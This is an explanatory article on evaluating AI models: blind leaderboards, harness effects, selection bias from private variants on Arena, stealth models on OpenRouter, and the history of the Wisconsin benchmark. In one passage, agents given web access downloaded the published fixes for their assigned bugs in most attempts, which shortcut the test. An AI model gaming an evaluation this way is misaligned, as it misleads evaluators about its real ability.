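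In August 2026, Arena began breaking down its Agent Mode results by type of task, and the order of the models changed while users still did not see the models' names. Arena reports that Claude Opus 5 at high effort came first overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol led on coding. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eighth overall and third for chat. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did reasonably well on coding but fell more than twenty places on chat.

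Narrower categories also get fewer votes. A thousand untied votes give a margin of error of about 3 points on a win rate. If those votes are split evenly among ten categories, the margin in each is about 10 points, and some model will probably look like a specialist by luck. A private evaluator is better off choosing a few categories in advance, based on the work it needs done.

### What GDPval's blind graders found

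Graders for OpenAI's GDPval benchmark did not see the models' names, but their comparisons still showed what each model was good at. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks are based on real work and take a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of them, experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and by people, and wrote down their reasons. A single comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted each of these tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

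Two expert graders agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Picking each winner at random would give 50%, so the graders shared some standards but often disagreed. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and did worse when grading work by strong OpenAI models.

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' own apps, which handled files better than the APIs did, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code. Each provider's file features could therefore affect the result while its name stayed hidden. However, Claude's app did not show time or token use, so the researchers could not compare Claude's cost with GPT-5's.

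Some graders may have recognised the models even though the researchers removed model names from the file names. The researchers left the work itself unchanged, and OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. OpenAI ran the study and a rival's model came first, which makes deliberate favouritism unlikely, but recognising the models could still have affected the graders' judgments.

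Claude Opus 4.1's work was at least as good as the human professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* lists 38.8% for GPT-5 at high effort and 12.4% for GPT-4o. The order was different for plain text, according to win rates in The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025).

| File format | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
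|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| Excel | 45% | 36% |
| Other formats | 50% | 49% |

Claude also won 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files. PDFs, Excel files and "other" formats made up over 80% of the work, so the overall score didn't show GPT-5's lead in plain text. The Decoder suggests that attractive layout may have swayed the graders, but the plain-text tasks also tended to come from different occupations, so format alone may not explain the gap.

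The graders' written reasons give a buyer more to act on. Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort these reasons by type of failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out a requested file in 7.8% of its samples, compared with 1.8% for Claude and 1.4% for GPT-5. Broken formatting affected 2.6% of Claude's samples and 5.1% of GPT-5's. But sorting reasons is less reliable than counting votes. In the 2025 preprint, the researchers credited GPT-5 with accuracy, including correct calculations. In the later conference version, they credited it only with following instructions, and all four models they analysed had factual error rates between 2.2% and 3.4%.

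These models are now old, and in later GDPval results the best model matched or beat the human professional about 74% of the time. Which of the newest models does better still depends on the type of work. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ranks below Claude Fable 5.2 overall but leads it by 1,318 to 1,271 at building interactive 3D scenes, as judged by human graders.

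Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark of 206 tasks but found it poor at software engineering. They also think GDPval was wrong to choose occupations by their share of the economy. Their benchmark covers fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. That choice is reasonable for tracking the most capable models, but an estate agent would learn more from GDPval, which includes property work.

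### What Agent Mode adds for long tasks

Paired votes are impractical for a task that takes hours, because few people want to supervise two agents doing the same job. Agent Mode, which Arena's *Product Changelog* dates to 4 June 2026, gives each user a single agent that can search the web, run commands, make images, and read and write files. A user might ask it to build a website and then spend an afternoon correcting its work.

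Agent Mode hides model names more thoroughly than Arena's ordinary battles do. Arena picks a model at random for each session and does not reveal its name even after the user gives feedback (Arena, 2026). The public ranking does show the names.

With no second answer to vote on, Arena scores each session on four signals:

- whether the user confirms that the task is done
- whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaint
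- whether the agent's next response fixes a problem the user has pointed out
- how few attempts the agent needs to recover from its own failed commands

For each of the four signals, Arena compares a model's average result with the average model's, then averages the differences. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, since no model gets easier users or tasks except by chance.

The signals have weaknesses. A user may approve work that contains an unnoticed error, and may praise an agent partly for its manner. Arena sometimes switches models during a session when a response is likely to fail, which could hide some of the first model's failures, depending on how Arena counts those sessions. Failed commands can also be hard to detect. Until October 2026, Arena detected them with simple rules that sometimes flagged correct tests and empty searches as errors. It now uses a judge model.

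Agent Mode is particularly useful for measuring cost. In Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 20.35% above average at a median of $6.17 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scores 13.72% above average at $0.75. A buyer can decide whether the higher score is worth about eight times the price. Arena counts only the first three tasks in each session. Later tasks cost more because the agent has to process everything that came before, so counting them would make a model look more expensive if people used it for longer.

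But Arena runs every model in its own harness, so the ranking doesn't measure how well Claude works in Claude Code or GPT in Codex. Arena also plans to vary parts of the harness at random, so that it can estimate their effects separately.

### How much the harness changes a ranking

Changing the harness can greatly alter the gap between two leading models. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four general harnesses, and also tested Claude and GPT in their makers' own harnesses. The table shows the share of 63 difficult command-line tasks that two of the models completed.

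| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| Maker's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 49.2% | 55.6% |

Claude led in OpenHands and trailed everywhere else. Its lead was only five tasks, which could easily be chance, but GPT's lead of 19 tasks in PI is much too large to be chance. The harness clearly changed the size of the gap, though it may not have changed which model was better.

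Part of the reason is how each harness handles mistakes. PI sets no time limit on commands, so in 34 runs on two of the benchmarks the agent waited on a final command that never finished. GPT usually set its own time limits. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action. This ended 48 runs by Kimi K3, which often left out a required part of its editing command.

A provider's own harness didn't always get the best score from its model. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on only two of the three benchmarks, and Codex didn't do so for GPT on any of them. An evaluator who uses each provider's own harness therefore learns what a typical customer gets, which may be less than the model can do.

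Other studies found much smaller effects. Liu and Han (2026), *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models on software repair in three harnesses and reran some combinations unchanged. On the hardest 45 tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the test. On a larger set, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1%, 93.1% and 93.4% in the three harnesses, but it failed so few tasks that a better harness could hardly have helped.

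Liu and Han did find large effects for particular pairs of harness and model. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it did not continue responses that had reached the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode led another harness by 14 points.

Models with very different abilities seem to keep the same ranking when the harness changes. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code kept the same order in three harness settings. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), scores for seven of nine models differed by at most 2.3 points between harnesses, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the range of scores due to the model was 5.2 times the range due to the harness. But the ranges across models include weak ones, so they are little help in choosing between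 the top two.

*OfficePrism* (2026), a test of office work, found a less reassuring median gap of 8.6 points between the same model's best and worst scores across five harnesses. Some of that gap is probably noise. If repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, for example, the best and worst scores from five identical harnesses would typically differ by almost 5 points.

The harness matters less than the choice between a strong model and a weak one, but it can easily matter more than the choice between two leading models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a typical case in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a software benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. A reader who saw only one of those scores could misjudge how Opus compared with a rival at 50%.

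Prompts can have effects of a similar size. For GDPval, OpenAI wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by 5 points. In a separate test, raising the model's reasoning effort added as much as 6.1 points.

### Running a named benchmark

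A named benchmark starts with a complete record of each system under test. Since any changed setting makes a different system under the MLCommons definition, the record should include:

- the exact version of the model and the dates of the test
- the reasoning effort, temperature and system prompt
- the harness and its version, with the tools, files and web access it provides
- the limits on time, output and conversation length, and what happens when the model reaches them

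The evaluator should then keep these settings fixed during the test. Li and colleagues accessed models through OpenRouter, a service that can send the same request to different hosts. They sent requests for each model only to its own maker and turned off automatic substitutes. The evaluator should also fix the harness version, since popular harnesses release more than two updates a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite.

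Benchmarks also change. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported a score of 61 for that model on the Intelligence Index. By mid-November the same model scored about 57, presumably because the firm had changed the tests. A buyer who compared a September score with a November one would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The next step is to run every model in two configurations, one with the same harness, tools and limits for all models and one that the model's provider recommends. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result for ARC-AGI-3 and labels them clearly. The common configuration shows how the models compare under equal conditions, and the recommended one shows what a customer can get by following the provider's advice.

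If the same model leads in both a common harness and the vendors' own apps, the choice is fairly easy. If the order changes, the buyer should give more weight to the configuration closest to the one it will use. For example, a company building its own agent should test the models in that agent, while an office buying subscriptions should test the apps. When the results are close, it is sensible to add a second common harness, because the first may happen to suit one of the models. Raters can still judge the finished work blind in either configuration.

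An evaluator should run each configuration at least twice to see how much the score varies when nothing has changed. The number of tasks matters even more. Liu and Han estimate that with 45 tasks, an evaluator would detect a difference of about 12 points between harnesses only half the time. With 445 tasks, the evaluator would detect a 5-point difference four times in five.

Cost should be measured per task, because prices per token can mislead. GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis found that the two cost about the same per task in Codex, because Astra used only a third as many tokens. On the firm's general index, Astra's token savings were too small to offset its higher price.

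If the results are simply pass or fail, it helps to go one step further:

cost per solved task = cost per attempt / share of tasks solved

In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per attempt in PI and solved 60.3% of the tasks, or about $7.70 per solved task. In DeepSeek Harness, it cost $19.94 per attempt and solved 52.4%, or about $38 per solved task. Claude Opus 5 cost about $67 per solved task in PI.

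Someone also has to check the work. GPT-5 produced GDPval's documents about 90 times as fast as people did, in roughly 4.5 minutes instead of 404. An expert then needed 109 minutes to review each one. If the expert redid the 61% that weren't better than a human's work, the average time would be:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

By this calculation, people using GPT-5 would have worked only about 1.12 times as fast as people working without it. The figure for GPT-4o is 0.87, so using it would have slowed people down. The calculation is harsh because it treats every losing document as unusable, though experts rated many of GPT-5's as acceptable. Still, it shows why an evaluator should record the time people spend checking the output as well as the time the model takes to produce it.

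The report should also include latency, preferably as a median and a slow case, such as the time within which 95% of tasks finish. A faster model can also score higher. In simulations of computer-use tasks, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes.

### Vendor settings, familiar tests and small gaps

Providers who recommend the settings for a test can choose ones that raise their own products' scores. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% in the benchmark's own software. OpenAI had argued in July that it uses the settings behind such scores in ChatGPT and Codex, and that a test without them misrepresents what customers get.

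OpenAI is right that customers can use these features, and a harness that discards a model's reasoning is a poor guide to a product that keeps it. But it would be unfair to compare Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score in the standard harness, because the rival might also improve with its own maker's settings. Publishing every model's score both in the standard harness and with its maker's settings solves most of this problem. The evaluator should also accept only settings that ordinary customers can use. It should spend equal time adjusting prompts for each model, because a 5-point gain from a special prompt, like GPT-5's on GDPval, is larger than many gaps between leading products.

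Companies can also tune their models to tests they know. MLCommons keeps its official prompts hidden and publishes a practice set, balanced so that a system should score about the same on both. A much better score on the practice set would suggest that the system had learned those prompts. A private evaluator can similarly adjust prompts and settings on one set of tasks, then keep them unchanged when testing the models on another.

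An agent with web access may be able to look up the answers even to hidden tasks. When Liu and Han gave agents web access in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix for the assigned bug in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off internet access. An evaluator who needs web search in the test can write new tasks whose answers aren't online.

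Readers may interpret a small gap according to what they already think of the companies. Someone who likes Claude may treat a 2-point lead for Claude as proof of quality and the same lead for Gemini as noise. The evaluator can reduce this bias by deciding in advance how large a difference would matter, and by printing the variation between repeated runs next to every score. It also helps to write the conclusions while the models are still identified only by code letters, and to add the names afterwards.

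### What outsiders can infer about architecture

Companies often don't disclose a commercial model's size or internal design, and benchmark scores are a poor way to infer them. MLCommons tests each system as a black box, by sending prompts and recording the responses. Under its definition, a system may contain several language models, or none, so an evaluator can't safely attribute a strength to any one model.

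When Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in one harness, DeepSeek's service passed the images in four tasks to a different model, V4.1 Flash. An outsider who saw only the results might have concluded that V4 Pro could process images itself.

Speed and price are equally ambiguous. A quick answer may come from a small model, faster chips or low demand at the data centre. OpenAI charges 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, but that could reflect a smaller network, cheaper hardware or competition. Some parts stay hidden even when the provider cooperates. For example, ARC Prize preserved Astra's reasoning between requests but could not read it.

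An evaluator can draw firmer conclusions about features that it can switch on and off. OpenAI's experiment supports the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol plays these games much better when it keeps its reasoning and summarises long conversations, although the experiment doesn't show how the network uses either. Buyers rarely need to know why one product works better than another. If a product finds the renewal dates in forty contracts with fewer errors than its competitor, at an acceptable price, an office can choose it without knowing whether the model, the file reader or the search tool made the difference.

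## When companies enter unreleased models without names

AI companies often test new models in public under code names before releasing them. On Arena, such a model takes part in ordinary blind votes, and the company sees its score before deciding what to release. On the routing service OpenRouter, developers can use a code-named model for real work without knowing who made it.

When a company enters an unreleased model under a code name, the company's reputation doesn't influence people's judgements, as in any blind comparison. The company can also quietly drop the model if it does badly, which is much harder after a public launch.

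### Private variants on Arena

LMSYS (2024), which then ran Arena, published its procedure for unreleased models in March 2024. Arena would add the model under an anonymous label and collect votes until its rating settled or the company withdrew it. The company would then privately receive the rating and up to 20% of the votes. A company could therefore enter several unreleased versions of a model (private variants) and release only the best-scoring one.

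*The Leaderboard Illusion*, which first appeared in April 2025, investigated how companies used this arrangement. The study drew on about two million Arena battles involving 243 public models from 42 providers. Arena left private models out of the data it released, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the models to identify themselves. On the main chat board, they attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google, 7 to Amazon, 2 to OpenAI and 1 to xAI. They attributed another 16 to Meta on the board for models that work with images.

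These counts are approximate because a model's answers about its own identity can be wrong. Several of Arena's own experimental routers, which pass prompts on to other models, gave ChatGPT as their identity. The study covered only three months, just before Meta released its Llama 4 models, so Meta's lead may partly reflect the timing. But private testing was clearly common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

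Eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals.

Arena and its critics disagreed about whether every company had the same opportunity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found no private variants from academic labs and concluded that only some providers knew they could enter several. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any provider could test as many models as Arena had capacity for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025. It also correctly pointed out that its policy had been public for a year. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly in future that companies could test several variants, which some providers could easily have missed before.

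### Why the best of several scores is too high

A rating based on a limited number of votes contains some random error. Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model, and the error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, which is roughly the error after 1,200 untied votes against evenly matched opponents. Some copies will score too high and others too low, and the average will be about right, but the highest score will usually overstate the model's strength.

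If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the average overestimate is:

overestimate = standard deviation of the error × m

Here m is the average highest value among N random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For ten draws, m is 1.54, so the best of ten copies scores about 15 points too high. For 27 draws, m is 2.00, so the best copy scores about 20 points too high. The table also shows the result with 3,000 votes per copy, which reduces the error to about 6.3 points.

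| Copies tested | m | Overestimate with a 10-point error | Overestimate with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 14 |

Most of the advantage comes from the first few copies. Going from 27 to 50 adds only one or two points.

Estimates from real votes are similar. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimated the effect by repeatedly resampling 4,676 Arena matches. Picking the best of 27 results added 45 points, but the typical model in this sample had only 163 matches. The median model has 3,464 votes when it first appears on the live ranking. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so the gain with that many votes would be about 10 points.

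A model with 10 extra points would win only one or two more votes in every hundred, which a user would hardly notice. The gain could still move it up several places on Arena's crowded chat leaderboard.

These calculations don't show that Meta gained 20 points, or any other amount. The researchers never saw the private variants' scores and don't know how Meta chose what to release. The 27 variants may also have belonged to several Llama 4 models, in which case Meta would have chosen among fewer versions of each.

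### Two entries for the same model

*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested the effect on the real site by entering Cohere's Aya Vision 8B twice under different code names, without telling Arena that the two were identical. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them.

LMArena objected that the 17-point gap was ordinary noise because the margins of error overlapped. It was right, since each score had a margin of roughly 21 points either way, which makes the gap only about 1.1 standard errors. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company can publish the higher score and discard the other. With margins of that size, the higher-scoring of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average.

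The researchers also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version, though luck may have widened the gap.

### Luck and real improvement

Arena's strongest objection concerned what a company gains by choosing among variants. An early version of the study included a simulation in which private testing raised a model's score by about 100 points. Arena argued in its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation had combined lucky votes with real differences between variants. A company's variants usually differ in their training or settings. If voters really prefer one, releasing it gives customers a model they are more likely to enjoy, which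 Arena considers one purpose of a benchmark.

Arena estimated the effect of luck alone at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points in the table. The revised study gives 17.7 points for the same case, but its approximation is too high for this number of variants.

The revised study also simulates variants that differ in quality, and finds that testing 20 of them raises the best score by about 50 points. For 20 draws, m is 1.87, so the scores must have had a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, random error would have a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Luck's share of the gain is the same as its share of the variance:

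6.3² / 27² ≈ 0.05

Under these assumptions, luck would explain only about 3 of the 50 points. The other 47 would come from choosing a variant that Arena's voters actually preferred, so more votes would not remove them.

A buyer whose users resemble Arena's voters should benefit when a company enters several variants and picks the one voters liked best, provided it sells that variant. But the practice could mislead someone comparing how good two companies are at building models, because one may have entered 20 variants and the other only one.

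Variants chosen because Arena's voters prefer them may also be no better at other tasks. Private testing gives companies more of the site's prompts to learn from. Cohere's share of these prompts rose from 5.9% with one private variant to 19.4% with three. To test how much this data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of it. On a test built from Arena prompts, the version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, while the version with 70% Arena data in its training examples won 49.9%. The second version scored slightly lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with 65.9% compared with 66.5%.

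LMArena replied that the test, Arena-Hard, uses 500 fixed prompts and a judge model, so a gain there doesn't prove a gain in live human votes. That is fair, but the experiment still suggests that companies can train a model for this kind of contest without making it more knowledgeable. The Decoder reports that Arena's team thought it would be good if testing helped companies fit their models to millions of people's preferences. That goal is reasonable for a chat assistant, but much less so for a model that will check contracts.

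### Whether fresh votes remove the bias

LMArena also argued that the bias quickly disappears as people vote on the released model. The new votes don't depend on whether the variant was lucky earlier, so its score should drift back to the right level.

How quickly that happens depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. Suppose the best of 27 identical variants has 3,000 votes from before release, and its score is 13 points too high. If Arena simply pools the old and new votes, the remaining overestimate is roughly:

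13 × old votes / (old votes + new votes)

After 2,000 new votes, the score is still about 8 points too high, and it takes about 10,000 to reduce the overestimate to 3 points. If Arena instead discards the old votes, the bias disappears at once, but with only 2,000 votes the score has a margin of error of about 15 points. Arena can restrict a score to recent votes, as it did in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

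Arena is right that the bias is modest and shrinks, but it shrinks less quickly than Arena claims if the old votes still count. The score is least reliable at launch, when a company is most likely to advertise it.

A private evaluator can make the same mistake by trying ten system prompts on each model and reporting only the best score. That score will overestimate the model's performance, even if the tasks are secret. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) explains that this kind of bias persists on private benchmarks because it comes from sampling noise. The evaluator can correct for it by running the winning prompt again on new tasks and reporting only the second score.

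### Llama 4 Maverick

Fresh votes don't help if people are voting on a different model from the one the company released. In April 2025, Arena's ranking included Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which was a different version from the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had released for download.

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also put the downloadable version on its site for separate testing, published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles for people to inspect, and promised to update its policies.

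The voters had done nothing wrong, and the site had hidden the name properly. The experimental version may well have deserved its votes, but a developer who downloaded Llama 4 Maverick because of that score would have received a different model from the one tested. Another 100,000 votes on the experimental version would have made its score more precise without measuring the model that developers could download.

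The word "Experimental" in the name was a clue, but readers couldn't tell from it what Meta had changed. This kind of mismatch is probably more serious for a buyer than a few points of selection bias. A buyer can check for it by comparing the exact model name in the ranking with the one in the company's API. If the names differ, the score may not apply to the API model.

### The rules now in force

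Arena still lets companies test several private variants when it has the capacity. Each variant gets its own code name and normally stays in testing until it has at least 1,000 votes, though the company can withdraw it sooner. Arena reports the results privately. But once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score.

If a company releases a model after testing it anonymously, Arena marks its score as "preliminary" until the model has enough fresh votes. Arena introduced this rule in September 2025, and it covers every model tested this way. Under the May 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025), a similar warning applied only if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and it ended after 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule doesn't specify how many votes are enough or whether the old votes still count.

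Other rules address the problem in the Maverick case. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, allows a model to enter the ranking shortly before its general release if visitors to Arena can already chat with it by name. The company must publicly promise to release it within two weeks and confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it. The April version also let providers choose a system prompt for a public model, but the current version omits that permission.

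*The Leaderboard Illusion* had called for two stricter rules, under which Arena would permanently publish the scores of all private variants and limit how many a company could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena has adopted neither. Companies have an understandable reason to resist the first rule, since they might stop testing unfinished models if every poor result became public.

A good compromise would be to print the number of private variants beside each new model's score. A reader who saw "best of 27" could use that and the number of votes to estimate how inflated the score might be, and the company wouldn't have to reveal what it had tried. A company could lower the count by describing some variants as different products, but the count would still be more informative than the word "preliminary".

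### Arena's paying customers

Arena sells evaluations to AI companies, among others, according to its FAQ, so some of the companies it ranks may also be its customers. It has a financial reason to keep them happy, and perhaps to avoid limits on private testing that would make its services less useful to them.

This is a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that anyone has bought a higher score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* accuses Arena of favouring large providers through its testing and sampling policies, not of selling places in the ranking.

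Arena responds mainly by pointing to its openness. It publishes its ranking software and some of its data, which it says anyone can use to audit the leaderboard, and it says the same testing rules apply to every provider. Outsiders can check whether the software calculates the ratings correctly from the votes they have, but those votes don't show how many private variants a company abandoned.

LMArena has also weakened its promise of openness. In May 2025, it promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year so that others could reproduce it. Under its current policy, it promises to share only portions of the data. Regular audits by an outside body that could see the private tests and the list of paying customers would address the concern much better.

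### Stealth models on OpenRouter

On OpenRouter, a code-named model is called a stealth model. Developers choose it knowingly and use it in their own software, often for hours at a time. Three examples from 2026 came from Chinese companies.

Pony Alpha appeared in February and turned out to be Z.ai's GLM-5. Hunter Alpha followed on 11 March. Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* reported speculation that it was DeepSeek's next model, but it came from Xiaomi. Ox Alpha appeared on 20 August, and OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) now identifies it as Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash.

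Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro joined Arena's rankings under its own name nine days after appearing anonymously as Hunter Alpha, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so six days after appearing as Ox Alpha. Because the gaps were so short, the anonymous periods probably served partly to advertise the launches.

Testing Ox Alpha was still more demanding than casting a typical Arena vote, which often follows a short exchange. The model could accept about a million tokens of input, and its maker intended it for long programming tasks. A developer could connect it to a familiar coding tool, give it a whole project and check its work that afternoon. A vote on a good first answer would not reflect mistakes the model might make later, such as forgetting an instruction, breaking a working feature or repeatedly calling a tool incorrectly.

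Unlike a model in Arena's Agent Mode, a stealth model runs in whatever software the developer already uses, so the trial can reveal problems with that combination. The trial also shows whether people keep using the model. OpenRouter publishes each model's traffic over time, and a developer who is still using a model on the fifth day has probably found it useful for something.

### What distorts the trial

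Ox Alpha was free for a week, according to tbreak, and *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* gives its capacity as 100 trillion tokens a day. High traffic during that week can't show whether people would choose the model at its normal price. Developers may send a free model large, unimportant jobs that they would never pay for, and they may forgive mistakes that would annoy them if they were paying.

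The users are also an unusual group, because people on OpenRouter pick the stealth model themselves. They follow news about new models, know how to connect one to their software and have time to experiment. Many are probably curious about who made the model. An office worker who needs a reliable assistant is unlikely to be among them. Arena's Agent Mode avoids part of this problem by assigning models at random.

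Hiding the maker's name doesn't stop people from guessing it. When Reuters questioned Hunter Alpha, its replies described it as a Chinese model with training data up to May 2025. Developers who believed the false rumours that DeepSeek had made the model may have judged it by DeepSeek's reputation. Nobody measured how much this affected opinions of Hunter Alpha. An evaluator could measure this by asking users who they think made the model and comparing the ratings from people with different guesses.

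Public praise is weak evidence too. Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, called Ox Alpha "very impressive", but tbreak notes that Stripe was buying OpenRouter at the time. He may have been sincere and still had a reason to welcome the attention.

The company can also wait for the public reaction before attaching its name, and withdraw the model without comment if developers dislike it. The three models here all have known makers. They are a poor guide to how stealth models usually perform, because failures attract less attention and may never be named.

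The best evidence that developers value a stealth model comes after the free period, when they know the maker and have to pay. If 1,000 developers use the model during its free week and 80 are still using it a month later, those 80 have shown that they value it. The other 920 may have left because of the price, the name or the quality, and a survey could help separate these reasons.

A company considering the stealth model can run its own blind comparison with the model it already uses, without waiting for such figures. It should repeat the test on the released model before buying, because the maker may have changed it since the first test.

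### Identifying Ox Alpha

Developers tried to identify Ox Alpha by its technical fingerprint. One, who goes by unclecode, compared it with known models on nine tests. According to SiliconANGLE, Ox Alpha matched Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on six, including all four that measured how it divided text into tokens. The best candidate from any other company matched on at most two of those four.

This was good evidence, but unclecode warned that it proved only shared infrastructure. A company can run two different models on the same system. Other testers suspected Xiaomi, and one reading of the token counts suggested a tokenizer that OpenAI had developed.

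OpenRouter later confirmed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. The fingerprint tests had identified the right company and model family, but had pointed to GLM-5.3. A fingerprint can only match a model to others available for comparison, so an unreleased model will tend to resemble the most closely related public one.

Two models in one family can differ in price, speed and ability, so a developer who knew only Ox Alpha's family and assumed the model was GLM-5.3 could have budgeted for the wrong one.

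### What users give away

People who try a stealth model send their data to a company they can't identify. OpenRouter states that Ox Alpha's provider kept prompts and responses but did not use them for training. During the trial, users had to trust this promise without being able to look up the company's security record, find out which country's laws applied to it or check whether it competed with their employer.

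Learning the name later doesn't solve the problem. Someone whose employer bans sending code to Z.ai, for example, would have discovered the breach only after Z.ai had the code. The terms could also be confusing, because some coverage at launch said that Ox Alpha kept no data, which conflicts with OpenRouter's statement.

Arena's visitors take a similar risk, though usually with shorter prompts. Arena removes personal information before it shares conversation data with providers, but a model must receive the prompt to answer it. Cohere's records held 567,319 entries from Arena, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* used some of them to study repeated questions. If one of the two models in a battle is a private variant, the visitor may never learn which company received the prompt.

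Arena advises people to leave out sensitive information. This is harder on OpenRouter, because a useful test of a coding model may require a whole project. A developer can use open-source code instead, and a shop can replace its customer records with invented ones. If the test requires real data, it is better to wait until the company has put its name on the model and the buyer can read its terms.

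## Publishing results with or without company names

After a test, the evaluator must decide whether to name the companies. The choice determines who can act on the results and can affect whether a company cooperates with the test. Database researchers faced the same choice in the 1980s, and the industry's reaction still shapes software licences.

### The Wisconsin benchmark

In the early 1980s, David DeWitt, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill of the University of Wisconsin developed a standard set of queries for testing relational databases. They published results for several named commercial products and for DIRECT, DeWitt's own research system.

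Oracle's database did badly in the figures Luu gives in *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired*. It scored over 300 at joining two tables without an index, where lower is better, while the commercial version of Ingres scored 1.8. The IDM/500, a specialised machine, also scored over 300 on that test, but with an index it scored about 0.5, compared with Oracle's 7.9. The researchers' own system, DIRECT, had the worst score on the indexed test, at 10.2, so they hadn't picked only tests that flattered their work.

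In *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, DeWitt told Dyck (2002) that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, phoned the department head and demanded DeWitt's dismissal. The university kept him. Soon afterwards, DeWitt said, "everybody" except IBM added a licence term that banned customers from publishing benchmark results. Such terms are now called DeWitt clauses. The story about Ellison rests largely on what DeWitt remembered about twenty years later. In *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, a retrospective on the project, DeWitt writes only that an unnamed chief executive repeatedly complained to the department about unfair treatment.

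In the retrospective, DeWitt argues that the benchmark mattered mainly because it named products. Vendors published new figures with each release, their rivals had to respond, and customers began to ask for the results. Vendors also had to fix the weaknesses that the tests exposed, and the large differences of 1983 gradually disappeared. DeWitt thinks the industry would have dismissed the benchmark as "an academic curiosity" if it had not named products.

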